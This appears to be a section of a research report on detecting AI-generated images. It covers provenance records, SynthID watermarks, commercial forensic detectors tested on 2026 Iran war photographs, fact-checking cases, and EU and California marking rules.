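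OpenAI's developer documentation, *Content provenance*, describes an automated check that gives separate results for the signed record and the watermark, with no combined verdict. The result for the record is "detected" only if the record passes validation, OpenAI issued it, and it lists an act of AI generation. A valid record from another company therefore gives "not detected", even if it states that AI made the image. In the documentation's example, the check finds a signed record but no watermark, so the absence of one does not contradict the presence of the other.

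According to OpenAI's help page on provenance signals, a positive result indicates that an OpenAI tool processed the file, but not whether the tool generated the whole picture or edited somebody's photograph. It also does not identify the user or the prompt. A negative result has many possible causes. For example, the image may be older than the marks, or someone may have stripped the record and damaged the watermark. Some OpenAI images never had both marks, because the company's coverage of images generated through its developer interface excludes models it plans to retire soon, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5.

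OpenAI's 2026 publications do not say whether it has withdrawn the classifier. The company could still use it internally or share it with selected testers. The May announcement mentions it once, as a 2024 research preview whose lessons informed the new tool. The help page lists only marks deliberately added to images, not a classifier. The public tool checks images only for the signed record and the watermark.

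The new tool cannot identify some older images that the classifier probably would have recognised. For example, a screenshot of a DALL-E 3 picture from 2024 has no signed record, because taking the screenshot removed it, and no SynthID mark, because OpenAI had not yet adopted SynthID.

OpenAI has not explained why it moved away from the classifier. One likely reason is that it would have had to update the classifier for each new image model, as the cross-generator tests suggest, whereas it can put the same watermark into the output of all of them. Another is that the classifier confused other generators' images with OpenAI's. A watermark that only OpenAI's products apply avoids this problem, however similar OpenAI's images are to Midjourney's.

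### How a planted signal differs from a natural trace

A simple hypothetical watermark shows why looking for a known signal can be much easier. The generator's maker secretly assigns a value wᵢ of +1 or −1 to each of n pixels by tossing a coin. To mark an image, the software adds wᵢ to each pixel, making it one level brighter or darker on a scale of 0 to 255, which a viewer would not notice.

To look for the mark, the detector first subtracts a smoothed copy of the image, which leaves a fine residual rᵢ at each pixel. It then computes the average:

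S = (1/n) · sum over i of wᵢ · rᵢ

In an unmarked image, the coin tosses have nothing to do with the residuals, so the positive and negative products mostly cancel. S is typically about σ/√n, where σ is the typical size of a residual. With n = 10,000 and σ = 10, that is 0.1. In a marked image, each product gains wᵢ², which is 1, so S rises to about 1 if the smoothing leaves the pattern intact. With a threshold of 0.5, and assuming that the random variation stays the same, the detector would give these results:

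| Image | Typical S | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| Marked | 1.0 | almost 100% |
| Marked, half the signal left after compression | 0.5 | 50% |
| Marked, 30% of the signal left | 0.3 | 2% |

The false positive rate in the first row comes from the coin tosses. It holds for any image made without the secret pattern, including photographs, paintings and the output of generators newer than the watermark. A forensic detector has no such guarantee, because its false positive rate depends on how much an image resembles the real images in its training data. Compression weakens the watermark and causes missed detections, but it does not raise the false positive rate.

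The decoder in a system like SynthID is also a trained network, so the difference from forensic detectors is smaller than in the example. Training helps the decoder cope with cropping and resizing, which would move the pixels out of line with the secret pattern. But the coin-toss calculation no longer applies, because the network may respond to something in an unmarked photograph that resembles the mark. The decoder's developer therefore has to measure its false positive rate on real images, as the developer of a forensic detector does.

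Watermarks still have an important advantage because the generator's maker chooses the signal. The maker can choose a strong one, keep it the same across versions of the generator and make it different from other companies' signals. A forensic detector has to rely on traces that a generator leaves by accident, and these can disappear with the next version.

A hypothetical watermark detector that found 90% of the marked DALL-E 3 images in the collection of 100,000 and wrongly flagged 0.01% of all other images would make 900 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones. Almost 99% of its flags would be right, although it would miss more DALL-E 3 images than OpenAI's classifier. In this example, a low false positive rate on other generators' images matters more than a few extra detections.

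People can also try to remove a watermark deliberately. Anyone with access to the detector could alter an image repeatedly until the detector no longer finds the mark. OpenAI forbids this in its documentation and limits the number of checks. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, notes in a guide to detection tools that internet users have already created software meant to remove SynthID.

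### Two pictures of Mitch McConnell

Watermarks can supplement ordinary fact-checking, as a case from July 2026 shows. Mitch McConnell, a US senator from Kentucky, had gone to hospital in June and had hardly appeared in public since. On 7 July, an X account posted a picture of him in a hospital bed, apparently on life support. Payne (2026), in the Lead Stories fact check *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, ran the picture through OpenAI's public tool, which found a SynthID watermark from OpenAI. Payne also pointed out tubes that merged into one another and did not clearly connect to anything, and found no credible news reports of the scene.

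Another fact-checking site, Snopes, also found the watermark. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) reported that the mark had survived screenshots as the picture spread across Reddit and X. Google supplied only the watermarking technology, though the headline could suggest that a Google product made the picture. The distinction matters for attribution because several companies now use the same system.

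Screenshots can still prevent detection, even though one mark survived. In a small test for eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), OpenAI's tool recognised an original ChatGPT image but not a screenshot of it. Google's Gemini chatbot recognised a cropped image from Google's own model but not an image from ChatGPT. The test used too few images to estimate error rates, but it shows that at the time, a user had to check with the right company even though both used SynthID.

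On 12 July, McConnell's office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility, and many people called that one fake too. PolitiFact's *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (2026) reported that the tools from OpenAI and Google found no marks this time. An image from a generator that doesn't add these marks would have given the same result, so PolitiFact also consulted two forensic experts. Matthew Stamm, who had helped develop the constrained CNN filter ten years earlier, analysed the pixels with a newer method from his laboratory. Hany Farid's team at GetReal Security examined faces, lighting and shading. Neither found evidence of AI generation.

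Forensic analysis was useful here because there was no mark to find. But a forensic detector can miss fakes, particularly those from unfamiliar generators, and McConnell's office was the only source of the photograph. Some of the best evidence about the photograph's history was the newspaper McConnell was holding, whose visible page matched the sports section of *The Washington Post* for 12 July 2026. This counted against the claim, repeated by the chatbot Grok, that the photograph dated from 2023.

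The watermark has helped in other cases. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used it to show that OpenAI's tools had produced a picture of the home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a headscarf (*AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online*, 2026). In Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets*, Farid called the SynthID mark in those pictures "highly compelling" evidence that somebody had generated or edited them with AI. Snopes mentions the mark in nearly all its articles on fake images, but advises against relying on it alone.

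The phrase "generated or edited" does not establish whether a picture shows something real. Full Fact explains in *Story about struggling nurse posted on MP's social media accounts is 'fictional'* that the watermark cannot distinguish a complete fabrication from a real photograph that someone has only brightened with AI, a limit Google has also acknowledged. Re-encoded photographs pose the same problem for forensic detectors.

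### Contradictory answers from Gemini

For a long time, most people could check for Google's watermark only by asking Gemini. The chatbot looks for the mark and uses "its own reasoning" to write an answer, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that it now checks for Content Credentials too. The user therefore sees a language model's account of the checks, which can be wrong even if the watermark decoder worked correctly.

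The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes an early example. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept uploaded the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's version to Gemini, and later repeated the check on the White House picture twice:

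| Check | Gemini's answer about the White House picture |
|---|---|
| First | SynthID indicated that Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of it |
| Second | It was an authentic photograph, with no mention of SynthID |
| Third | SynthID indicated that Google AI had not made it |

The second answer was wrong, since the White House did not dispute that the picture was doctored. The other two answers contradict each other about which tool was used, and there was no independent way to check. Gemini either reported a nonexistent watermark at first or missed a real one later. Google could not reproduce the first result and gave The Intercept no explanation. The comparison with Noem's version was stronger evidence of the edit than any of Gemini's answers, but it could not identify the software.

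Lead Stories later found a repeatable error, which Schenk describes in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*. The test used a real photograph, a real video, and an image and a video that Gemini had generated. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded one file, asked about a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a second file and repeated the question. Two chats began with real content and two with generated content. Each time, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second, producing false positives or false negatives depending only on the order of the files.

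Several colleagues reproduced the error with other files. Schenk suspected that Gemini was mixing up the results after the detector returned them, which would mean the watermark was not at fault. In July 2026, Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm this.

The Intercept's January case remains unexplained. The same error does not obviously account for it. In the outlet's first check, Gemini gave different answers for the White House picture and Noem's version within a single chat, so it was not simply repeating one result.

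On 7 October 2026, Google opened a separate website for checking files, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Until then, only journalists and other testers could use a pilot version. According to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026), the new detector covers content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao, so users no longer have to guess which of these companies to ask. Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that it would soon cover Apple's models as well.

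### Five disputed flags

A dedicated website removes the chatbot as a source of error, but the detector behind it can still be wrong. Two weeks after the launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Full Fact called the images "apparently real". Google updated the detector after the investigation.

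The posters' statements do not prove that the flags were false. A staff member might have brightened a photograph with an AI tool without the politician knowing. The label "made or edited" would then be correct, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the scene was invented. The update makes a fault in the detector more plausible, though Google could also have responded to a misleading label by changing only the wording.

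Five cases also do not establish a false positive rate, which depends on how many genuine photographs the detector checked. If it checked 1,000, the rate would be 0.5%, no better than the upper limit that OpenAI reported for its classifier in 2024. If it checked 100,000, the rate would be 0.005%, but at that rate it would still wrongly flag about 500 of every ten million genuine photographs.

False alarms from a watermark detector could do more harm than those from a forensic detector, because experts treat a detected mark as strong evidence. A fact-checker can ask for the original camera file of a disputed photograph. If that file has no mark and shows the same scene as the published version, the detector's flag is no reason to think AI changed what the picture depicts.

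## Five commercial detectors on photographs from the 2026 Iran war

Genuine news photographs have no AI watermark, and few carry a signed record. Readers who doubt one often upload it to a commercial forensic detector. In May 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit of five such detectors. It tested them on pictures from the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The detectors' makers keep most details of their architectures secret, so the audit tests forensic detectors in general, not CNNs in particular.

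### Fifteen photographs in three versions

For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) chose 15 authentic images from Reuters, the Associated Press, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and Google Earth. They used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to edit five images each, making a light and a heavy edit of every image. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred unimportant parts of the background. The heavy edit changed what the picture showed, for example by adding a missile strike on a ship or smoke over a nuclear facility. The team cropped Gemini's versions to remove the watermark.

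They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of each tool and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated":

| Tool | Genuine images flagged | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | 9 of 15 or 73% (the published figures conflict) |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (7%) | 87% | 15 of 15 (100%) |
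| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 80% | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 93% | 12 of 15 (80%) |

The tools gave 10 false alarms in 75 verdicts on genuine images (13.3%), nine of them from ZeroGPT and ScamAI. Hive's result for heavy edits is uncertain because 73% of 15 is 11, not nine. Either way, Hive caught more heavy edits than Sightengine and fewer than the other three tools.

ScamAI flagged more of the light edits than the heavy ones, so its verdicts did not indicate how much an edit had changed the picture's meaning.

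A few months earlier, *The New York Times* ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots (Thompson, *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*). Most of the tools missed AI edits to real photographs, including the White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, whereas three of NewsGuard's five tools caught at least 80% of the heavy edits. The editing software may explain part of the difference, because chatbots often regenerate the whole photograph instead of pasting in a patch.

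### What 15 images can establish

A detector with a false positive rate of p labels all 15 genuine images correctly with probability (1 − p)¹⁵, which is about 5% when p = 18%. Hive and Sightengine made no errors on these images, which is good evidence against a rate above 18% but is compatible with 5% or even 10%. ScamAI's six false positives are compatible with any rate from about 16% to 68%.

The 13.3% figure is also less precise than a rate based on 75 independent verdicts, because the verdicts cover only 15 images and one unusual image can fool several tools. The evidence for a gap between ScamAI and Hive is somewhat stronger. ScamAI was wrong about six images that Hive got right, and the reverse never happened. If the two tools were equally prone to false alarms, all six differences would favor the same tool only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). However, a large gap is more likely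 to arise by chance when comparing the best and worst of five tools.

A larger independent test covers three of the five. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SynCred-Bench*, used 450 real images and 600 fakes made with GPT Image 2. The last column shows the share of fakes caught when the false positive rate could not exceed 5%:

| Tool | Real images flagged | Fakes caught | Fakes caught under the 5% limit |
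|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0.9% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Sightengine | 5.6% | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| AI or Not | 6.7% | 53.7% | 50.4% |

The larger test provides much stronger evidence than NewsGuard's audit that Hive has a low false positive rate. Sightengine's 5.6% false positive rate is consistent with its clean record in the audit, since a detector with that rate would have a 42% chance of making no mistakes on 15 images. The larger test did not include ZeroGPT or ScamAI, which caused most of the audit's false alarms.

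The images were also of a different kind: notices, receipts, certificates, charts and screenshots. Yang and colleagues had edited some of the real ones by hand to cover more styles. People also did badly on them. In a sample of 200 images, the majority vote of five students caught 63% of the fakes but flagged 27% of the real images as fake.

Two further tests support Hive's low false-positive rate on still images. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), Hive flagged none of 200 real images, which is good evidence against a rate above 1.5%. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial tools on 232 political images from social media, about 200 of them fake. Its published figures imply that Hive and AI or Not each wrongly flagged one of the 32 real images, and that Hive missed 37 of the fakes and AI or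 Not missed 24.

The closest large test for news photographs is *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which includes 638 genuine photographs of public events and similar subjects. It covers no commercial detectors, but the false positive rates of its ten purely visual detectors ranged from 1.7% to 26.5%, so large differences between tools are not unique to NewsGuard's small sample.

### Trading false alarms for missed fakes

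Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more fakes. In *SynCred-Bench*, lowering Sightengine's false positive rate from 5.6% to 5% prevented at least three false alarms among the 450 real images, but Sightengine missed about 44 more of the 600 fakes.

A threshold can also be too high. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial tools on 79 deliberately difficult fakes, such as face swaps and AI photo edits, and 21 real images. At a threshold of 0.5, Hive flagged no real images but caught only 24 of the fakes, while Reality Defender caught 66 and flagged two real images. Yet their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.90 for Hive and 0.89 for Reality Defender, which means Hive was about as good at scoring fakes above real images. With a lower threshold, Hive would probably have caught many more fakes and flagged only a few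 real images. Sightengine caught 20 fakes and flagged no real images, but its AUC was only 0.70, so a lower threshold would have helped it less.

Hive and Sightengine may have missed so many heavy edits in NewsGuard's audit for the same reason. The verdicts alone cannot show whether the edited images scored just below 50% or close to zero.

Hive gives customers a score between 0 and 1 and lets them choose their own threshold, but Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary users rarely have the labelled images needed to set it well. The right threshold also depends on the use. A newsroom might accept more missed fakes to avoid wrongly accusing a photographer of fabrication, while a platform that only selects images for human review can tolerate more false alarms.

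### The companies' explanations and definitions

NewsGuard asked the companies about their errors. Dennis Ng, a co-founder of ScamAI, said that detectors generally need high-resolution images to recognise a photograph as real, and that the company could adjust its models for particular uses. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, the chief executive of AI or Not, also mentioned low image quality. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, blamed resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, which are common in news images from conflict zones.

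These explanations are plausible because compression strongly affects many forensic detectors, but NewsGuard did not test them by submitting the same photographs at different qualities. They also do not excuse the errors, because Hive and Sightengine labelled the same 15 images correctly, and a detector that needs clean, high-resolution files is poorly suited to pictures that people find on social media.

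The companies' advertised accuracies are little help in choosing a tool. AI or Not advertises 98.9%, based on its own test on a public academic dataset, but its balanced accuracy in *SynCred-Bench* was 73.5%. ScamAI advertises 95.3% and adds that accuracy varies with the type of media and attack. Lin and colleagues found that several companies claimed more than 98%, while four of the nine tools they tested were less than 65% accurate on images.

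The tools differ on edited photographs partly because their makers have different aims. Ng told NewsGuard that ScamAI classifies a real image as AI-manipulated if it detects any kind of AI filter. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said that its base model is designed to detect fully generated or heavily edited images and that the company has other models for lighter edits. Flagging one of NewsGuard's lightly edited photographs is therefore correct by ScamAI's definition but a false alarm by Sightengine's. Blachez and colleagues found no explanation in the tools themselves of how much editing leads to a verdict of "AI-generated".

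No definition fully solves the problem, because an AI model can change the evidence in a photograph even when the user only wants a clearer picture. Al-Monitor (2026) published an AFP report on authentic war photographs that people had "enhanced" with AI. In a widely shared example, a US pilot who had parachuted from his jet kneels in front of a Kuwaiti man and seems to have only four fingers on each hand. Labeling such a picture "real" would hide the changes, while labeling it "AI-generated" could lead readers to think the encounter never happened.

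At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images. Differing definitions can explain some of the disagreement about edited photographs, but none of the disagreement about genuine ones. Hive and Sightengine flagged no genuine images, so the tools disagreed on every genuine image that another tool flagged. The ten false alarms fell on six to ten images, depending on overlap. The remaining 25 to 29 disagreements were on the 30 edited images, so all five tools agreed on at most five of those.

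### A score of 96.9% for an authentic video

The most prominent false alarm of the war concerned a video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) traces the dispute to his video address of 12 March. A blurry still from the address seemed to show six fingers on one hand, and social media users concluded that the video was AI-generated and that Netanyahu was dead. Fact-checkers explained that the apparent sixth finger was the edge of his palm, but the chatbot Grok told users that it was a sign of AI.

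Three days later, Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem, in which he ordered coffee, joked about the rumours and held up his hands. Users ran the clip through Hive, which gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated. Anti-Israel and pro-Iran accounts shared the result as proof that Netanyahu had been killed.

The video was authentic. According to iAfrica, Reuters matched the background to stock footage of the café. The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026) reports that the café supplied photographs and surveillance footage from that day. The human rights organisation WITNESS had three independent teams of experts analyse the clip. They checked lip movements, facial motion, frequencies and inconsistencies between pixels, and none found significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some of their tools flagged the area around the coffee cup,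 which the experts attributed to the strong contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket.

The cause of Hive's high score is uncertain. Blachez and colleagues suggest that a filter or light edit had blurred the background. Experts consulted by WITNESS thought the blur and smooth skin probably came from a phone's portrait mode, which would mean nobody had edited the video after recording it. Hive did not reply to NewsGuard's questions.

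Hive's good record on still images is weak evidence of its reliability on video. In tests by Lin and colleagues, its AUC was 94.5 on images but only 78.0 on videos, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged three of 32 real videos. A stricter threshold would not have helped much with the café video, because it would have had to be above 96.9% to avoid flagging it. As with any detector, the score was not the probability that the clip was fake.

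People who want to discredit a photograph do not need a real detector to misclassify it. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examines coloured "heatmaps" that an X user posted as evidence that Erfan Kouchari's photographs of a strike in Tehran were AI-generated. Experts who reviewed the heatmaps said that they did not resemble the output of real forensic tools, and one thought that AI had produced them. Kouchari responded by posting the original photographs beside the edited versions published in the press. The same people were in identical positions in both, but the edited versions had much stronger colours and lighting.

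In another case, an account claimed that a *New York Times* photograph of a crowd in Tehran was fabricated. Its evidence included error level analysis, which resaves a JPEG and maps how much each area changes. The account applied it to a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons and text, so the result reflected the screenshot's compression and could not show whether the original photograph was authentic. The claim received more than 600,000 views on X.

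### Combining detectors with other evidence

Running several detectors helps only if the user decides in advance how to combine their verdicts. If a single flag were enough, the five tools in NewsGuard's audit would have wrongly flagged at least six of the 15 genuine images. A majority vote of three would have wrongly flagged at most one, because only three tools flagged any genuine images and one of those, AI or Not, flagged just one. It would also have caught at least 11 of the 15 heavy edits, but it would have flagged at least nine of the light edits. These bounds come from the same small sample as the other results.

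NewsGuard uses Hive for a first assessment but never relies on a single tool, according to iAfrica. Baroud advises users to combine detectors with source verification, reverse image search, metadata, publication history and reporting on the event. These checks can supply evidence that isn't in the pixels. In Kouchari's case, a second photographer had documented the same scene seconds later from a different position.

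Context can help AI models too. Yu and colleagues tested general-purpose models that accept both images and text on 126 fakes, first as posted and then cropped to the picture itself. Cropping removed captions, visible watermarks and other surroundings. It lowered these models' average detection rate by 12.8 points but raised the rate for purely visual detectors by 5 points.

Comparing an image with its original is especially useful for detecting local edits. *WildAIGC-Bench* includes a photograph submitted as proof that a fire hazard outside a shop had been cleared. An AI tool had removed two parked vehicles from it. None of the 24 detectors and general-purpose models tested both accepted the original and flagged the edited version, but anyone who sees the two side by side can spot the missing vehicles.

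## The EU Code of Practice and Microsoft's study of ways to authenticate media

The European Union and California now require companies to make their generators' output recognisable as AI-generated. Both rely mainly on marks that the generator adds, so they don't settle what to do about images without marks.

### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make sure it is detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically possible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

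The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name, even free of charge. A company that modifies another company's generator and releases the result also becomes a provider. The duty to mark output applies to providers outside the EU if people use their output in the EU, but unforeseeable or unauthorised use does not trigger it by itself. Websites that only display other people's images have no duty to mark them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

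The law exempts AI systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026) gives format conversion and minor cropping as examples. A picture that AI software has processed may therefore lawfully carry no mark.

The duty was originally due to start for all systems on 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems on the market before that date until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Newer systems still had to comply from 2 August. Providers do not have to mark images generated before 2 August, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

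### A signed record, a watermark and a free tool

The law does not specify how to mark an image. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, provides those details. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Other providers must show that their own measures are adequate.

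By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers. The European Commission's (2026) list includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX. It does not include Midjourney, Adobe or Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law.

Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that no single marking technique currently meets all four legal requirements for content that can spread online. Signatories must therefore give each image two marks:

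- Signed metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the image. The provider signs the record digitally and adds the time.
- An imperceptible watermark must mark the pixels themselves, as a backup in case somebody removes the record.

A provider may use a single technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well. Fingerprint lookup is optional and is not sufficient by itself.

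The required record covers only part of an image's provenance. The Code encourages but does not require providers to add the name of the system, the company and the type of edit, such as the removal of an object. If a user uploads an image that already has a signed record, the provider must try to preserve that record in the output. An image's history can therefore survive edits in several tools, but only if each tool preserves the record.

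Signatories must also offer a free tool that detects every type of mark they use. The tool must be open to the public if the images may be seen publicly. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for large volumes of requests, except those from regulators, the media, fact-checkers or researchers. The tool must show which technique produced its result. On request, it must also supply a signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a code computed from the submitted file, so that nobody can later attach the result to a different picture.

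If a provider replaces its tool, the new one must still recognise content that the old one could detect.

### Why forensic detection is optional

Measure 2.2 of the Code allows providers to add a forensic detector for images stripped of their marks. It does not require one, because such detectors "were not deemed mature enough" to meet the legal requirements when the Code came out. Providers that offer one may restrict its results to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers. The Code allows the same restriction for plain-text watermarks, which are also less reliable.

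The detector in Measure 2.2 only has to look for images from the provider's own system or the underlying model, much as OpenAI's classifier looked for DALL-E 3 images. The Code encourages research on detectors that work across providers, but does not require signatories to build one.

The measure gives no error rate to support its judgement that forensic detectors are immature. The tests that the Code sets for marks and their detectors show what a forensic detector would have to achieve in their place:

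| Property | Test | What a forensic detector would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Unaltered output | Recognise the provider's own images with a low error rate |
| Reliability | Other content | Avoid attributing photographs or other generators' images to the provider |
| Reliability | New samples | Work on images that played no part in development, as far as possible |
| Reliability | Variety | Work across different sizes and subjects |
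| Robustness | Changes to pixel values | Cope with noise, filtering, compression and screenshots |
| Robustness | Changes to geometry | Cope with mirroring, cropping, resizing, rotation and a new aspect ratio |
| Robustness | Passage through the physical world | Cope with printing and scanning, or with a camera pointed at a screen |
| Robustness | Local changes | Still work if a user has blurred the faces in a picture |
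| Robustness | Deliberate attacks | Resist attempts to hide or misrepresent an image's origin |

Providers must run these tests before release and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use.

OpenAI's classifier would probably have passed the test on unaltered output, but it would have had more trouble with other content because it sometimes attributed other generators' images to DALL-E 3. Robustness is also an obstacle for many detectors, since a single upload to a social network can make several of the changes in the table at once.

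The Code calls for low error rates but sets no pass mark for any of these tests, and providers may use their own internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Its requirements apply to the marking techniques together, so a fragile signed record can pass as part of a system with a strong watermark. Without a pass mark, nobody can calculate from the Code alone how far forensic detectors fall short, and it is hard to verify that watermarks are good enough.

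Compliance with the interoperability requirement is easier to verify because it has a deadline. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make it possible to check an image without trying each company's tool. They can use a shared tool, a common method for sending requests to the right detector, or a public "signpost" in the image that identifies the detector to use. A signpost would have helped the users who had to guess whether to ask OpenAI or Google about a SynthID watermark.

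### What California's detection tools must do

California's AI Transparency Act, which became operative in August 2026, also requires a free detection tool from providers whose publicly accessible generators have more than a million monthly users or visitors. Under the state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2*, the tool must let a user assess whether the provider's own system created or altered an image, video or audio file. It must also output any system provenance data (information about the AI system) that it detects, but must not reveal personal provenance data.

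The State of California's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) amended other parts of the Act but left this section unchanged.

The section does not limit the tool to looking for marks, so a provider could in principle use a forensic detector to help users assess an image's origin. But a forensic detector alone would not be enough, because it cannot read provenance data. The Act separately requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in their output, so a tool that reads this disclosure appears to satisfy the section. In the Microsoft study, Young and colleagues also interpret the section as requiring a tool that checks signed metadata, a watermark or both.

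When an image has lost its marks, a tool that finds none gives the user little help in assessing whether the provider's system made the image. The law arguably requires more in such a case, but its text names no forensic method and sets no accuracy standard for one.

Where feasible and reasonable, the hidden disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, and the individual image. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that it must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that no current method achieves this. They cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the image.

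From January 2027, California will also bar hosting platforms from knowingly offering generators that do not add the required disclosures. This could reduce the supply of generators without marks, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Large online platforms will have to detect standard provenance data in the content they distribute and show users any information it contains about AI generation. This duty also concerns data that somebody has attached or embedded, so platforms do not have to infer an image's origin from its natural traces.

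### Sixty combinations and one exact match

Young and colleagues examined how much a tool could establish by checking signed metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company such as Microsoft generates and signs the image on its own secure servers and keeps a copy of the signed metadata in a database. The watermark and the fingerprint's entry in a second database each contain an identifier that leads to this copy.

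The signed record contains a hard hash, a code computed from the exact contents of the image. Even a tiny change gives a different hash. The tool checks the signature, confirms that the signer is on a list of trusted parties, and compares the hash in the record with one it computes from the image. If somebody has stripped the record, the tool can use the watermark to find the stored copy and compare the hashes in the same way.

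A fingerprint in this study is a *soft* hash, which stays the same or nearly the same after small changes to the image. It can match an altered copy to the original, but two different images can also have the same fingerprint.

Each check has several possible results. For example, the tool may find a watermark but no record in the database, or may fail to reach the watermark decoder. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results and assigned each a level of confidence:

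| Confidence | Combinations | What the tool finds |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | The image exactly matches a signed record |
| Low | 10 | The watermark leads to a stored record, but the image does not match it exactly |
| Lowest | 18 | Only the fingerprint gives a match |
| None | 12 | No usable match |

In 16 of the 20 high-confidence combinations, the matching record is still attached to the image. In the other four, the tool recovers it through the watermark. None of the 20 depends on the fingerprint, and the model did not include a forensic detector.

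The 60 combinations are logical possibilities and are not equally likely, so the result does not mean that the method works for a third of images. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable evidence of any of the three kinds until signed metadata becomes more common.

"High confidence" also has a strict meaning here. The tool must establish that the image is an exact copy of the one the company signed and that nobody has changed the company's statements about it. If Facebook removes a generated image's record and shrinks and recompresses the image, the watermark may survive and lead to the correct record, but the hashes no longer match, so confidence is low. The watermark can still be good evidence that the company's generator was involved, but it cannot show what else somebody changed after the company signed the image.

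Young and colleagues therefore suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least separate them clearly from weaker ones. The Code instead requires signatories to give the public access to detectors for every type of mark on images, and their marking and detection systems must still work after compression or a screenshot. Under the Code, a public tool would report the watermark on the Facebook copy, whereas Young and colleagues would prefer to keep that result for investigators. A clear label could reconcile the two approaches, for example by saying that the watermark indicates the use of a particular AI system but that the file has changed since.

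### How a correct mark can mislead

An accurate mark can still mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to an authentic photograph. The AI tool correctly adds a watermark and records that it modified the image. A simple checking tool then displays "AI-generated or modified", and the attacker presents this as proof that the photographed event never happened.

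A checking tool can defeat the attack by displaying the original photograph and outlining the edited area, so that a user can see that the edit did not matter. This requires the signed record, because a watermark usually has room for little more than an identifier.

An attacker can also make a generated image look authentic by removing its marks, taking a screenshot, and using a stolen certificate to sign the screenshot as a camera photograph. The signature would be cryptographically valid, but its claim that the image came from a camera would be false. The checking tool could reject the signature only if somebody had reported the theft and the list of trusted signers was up to date.

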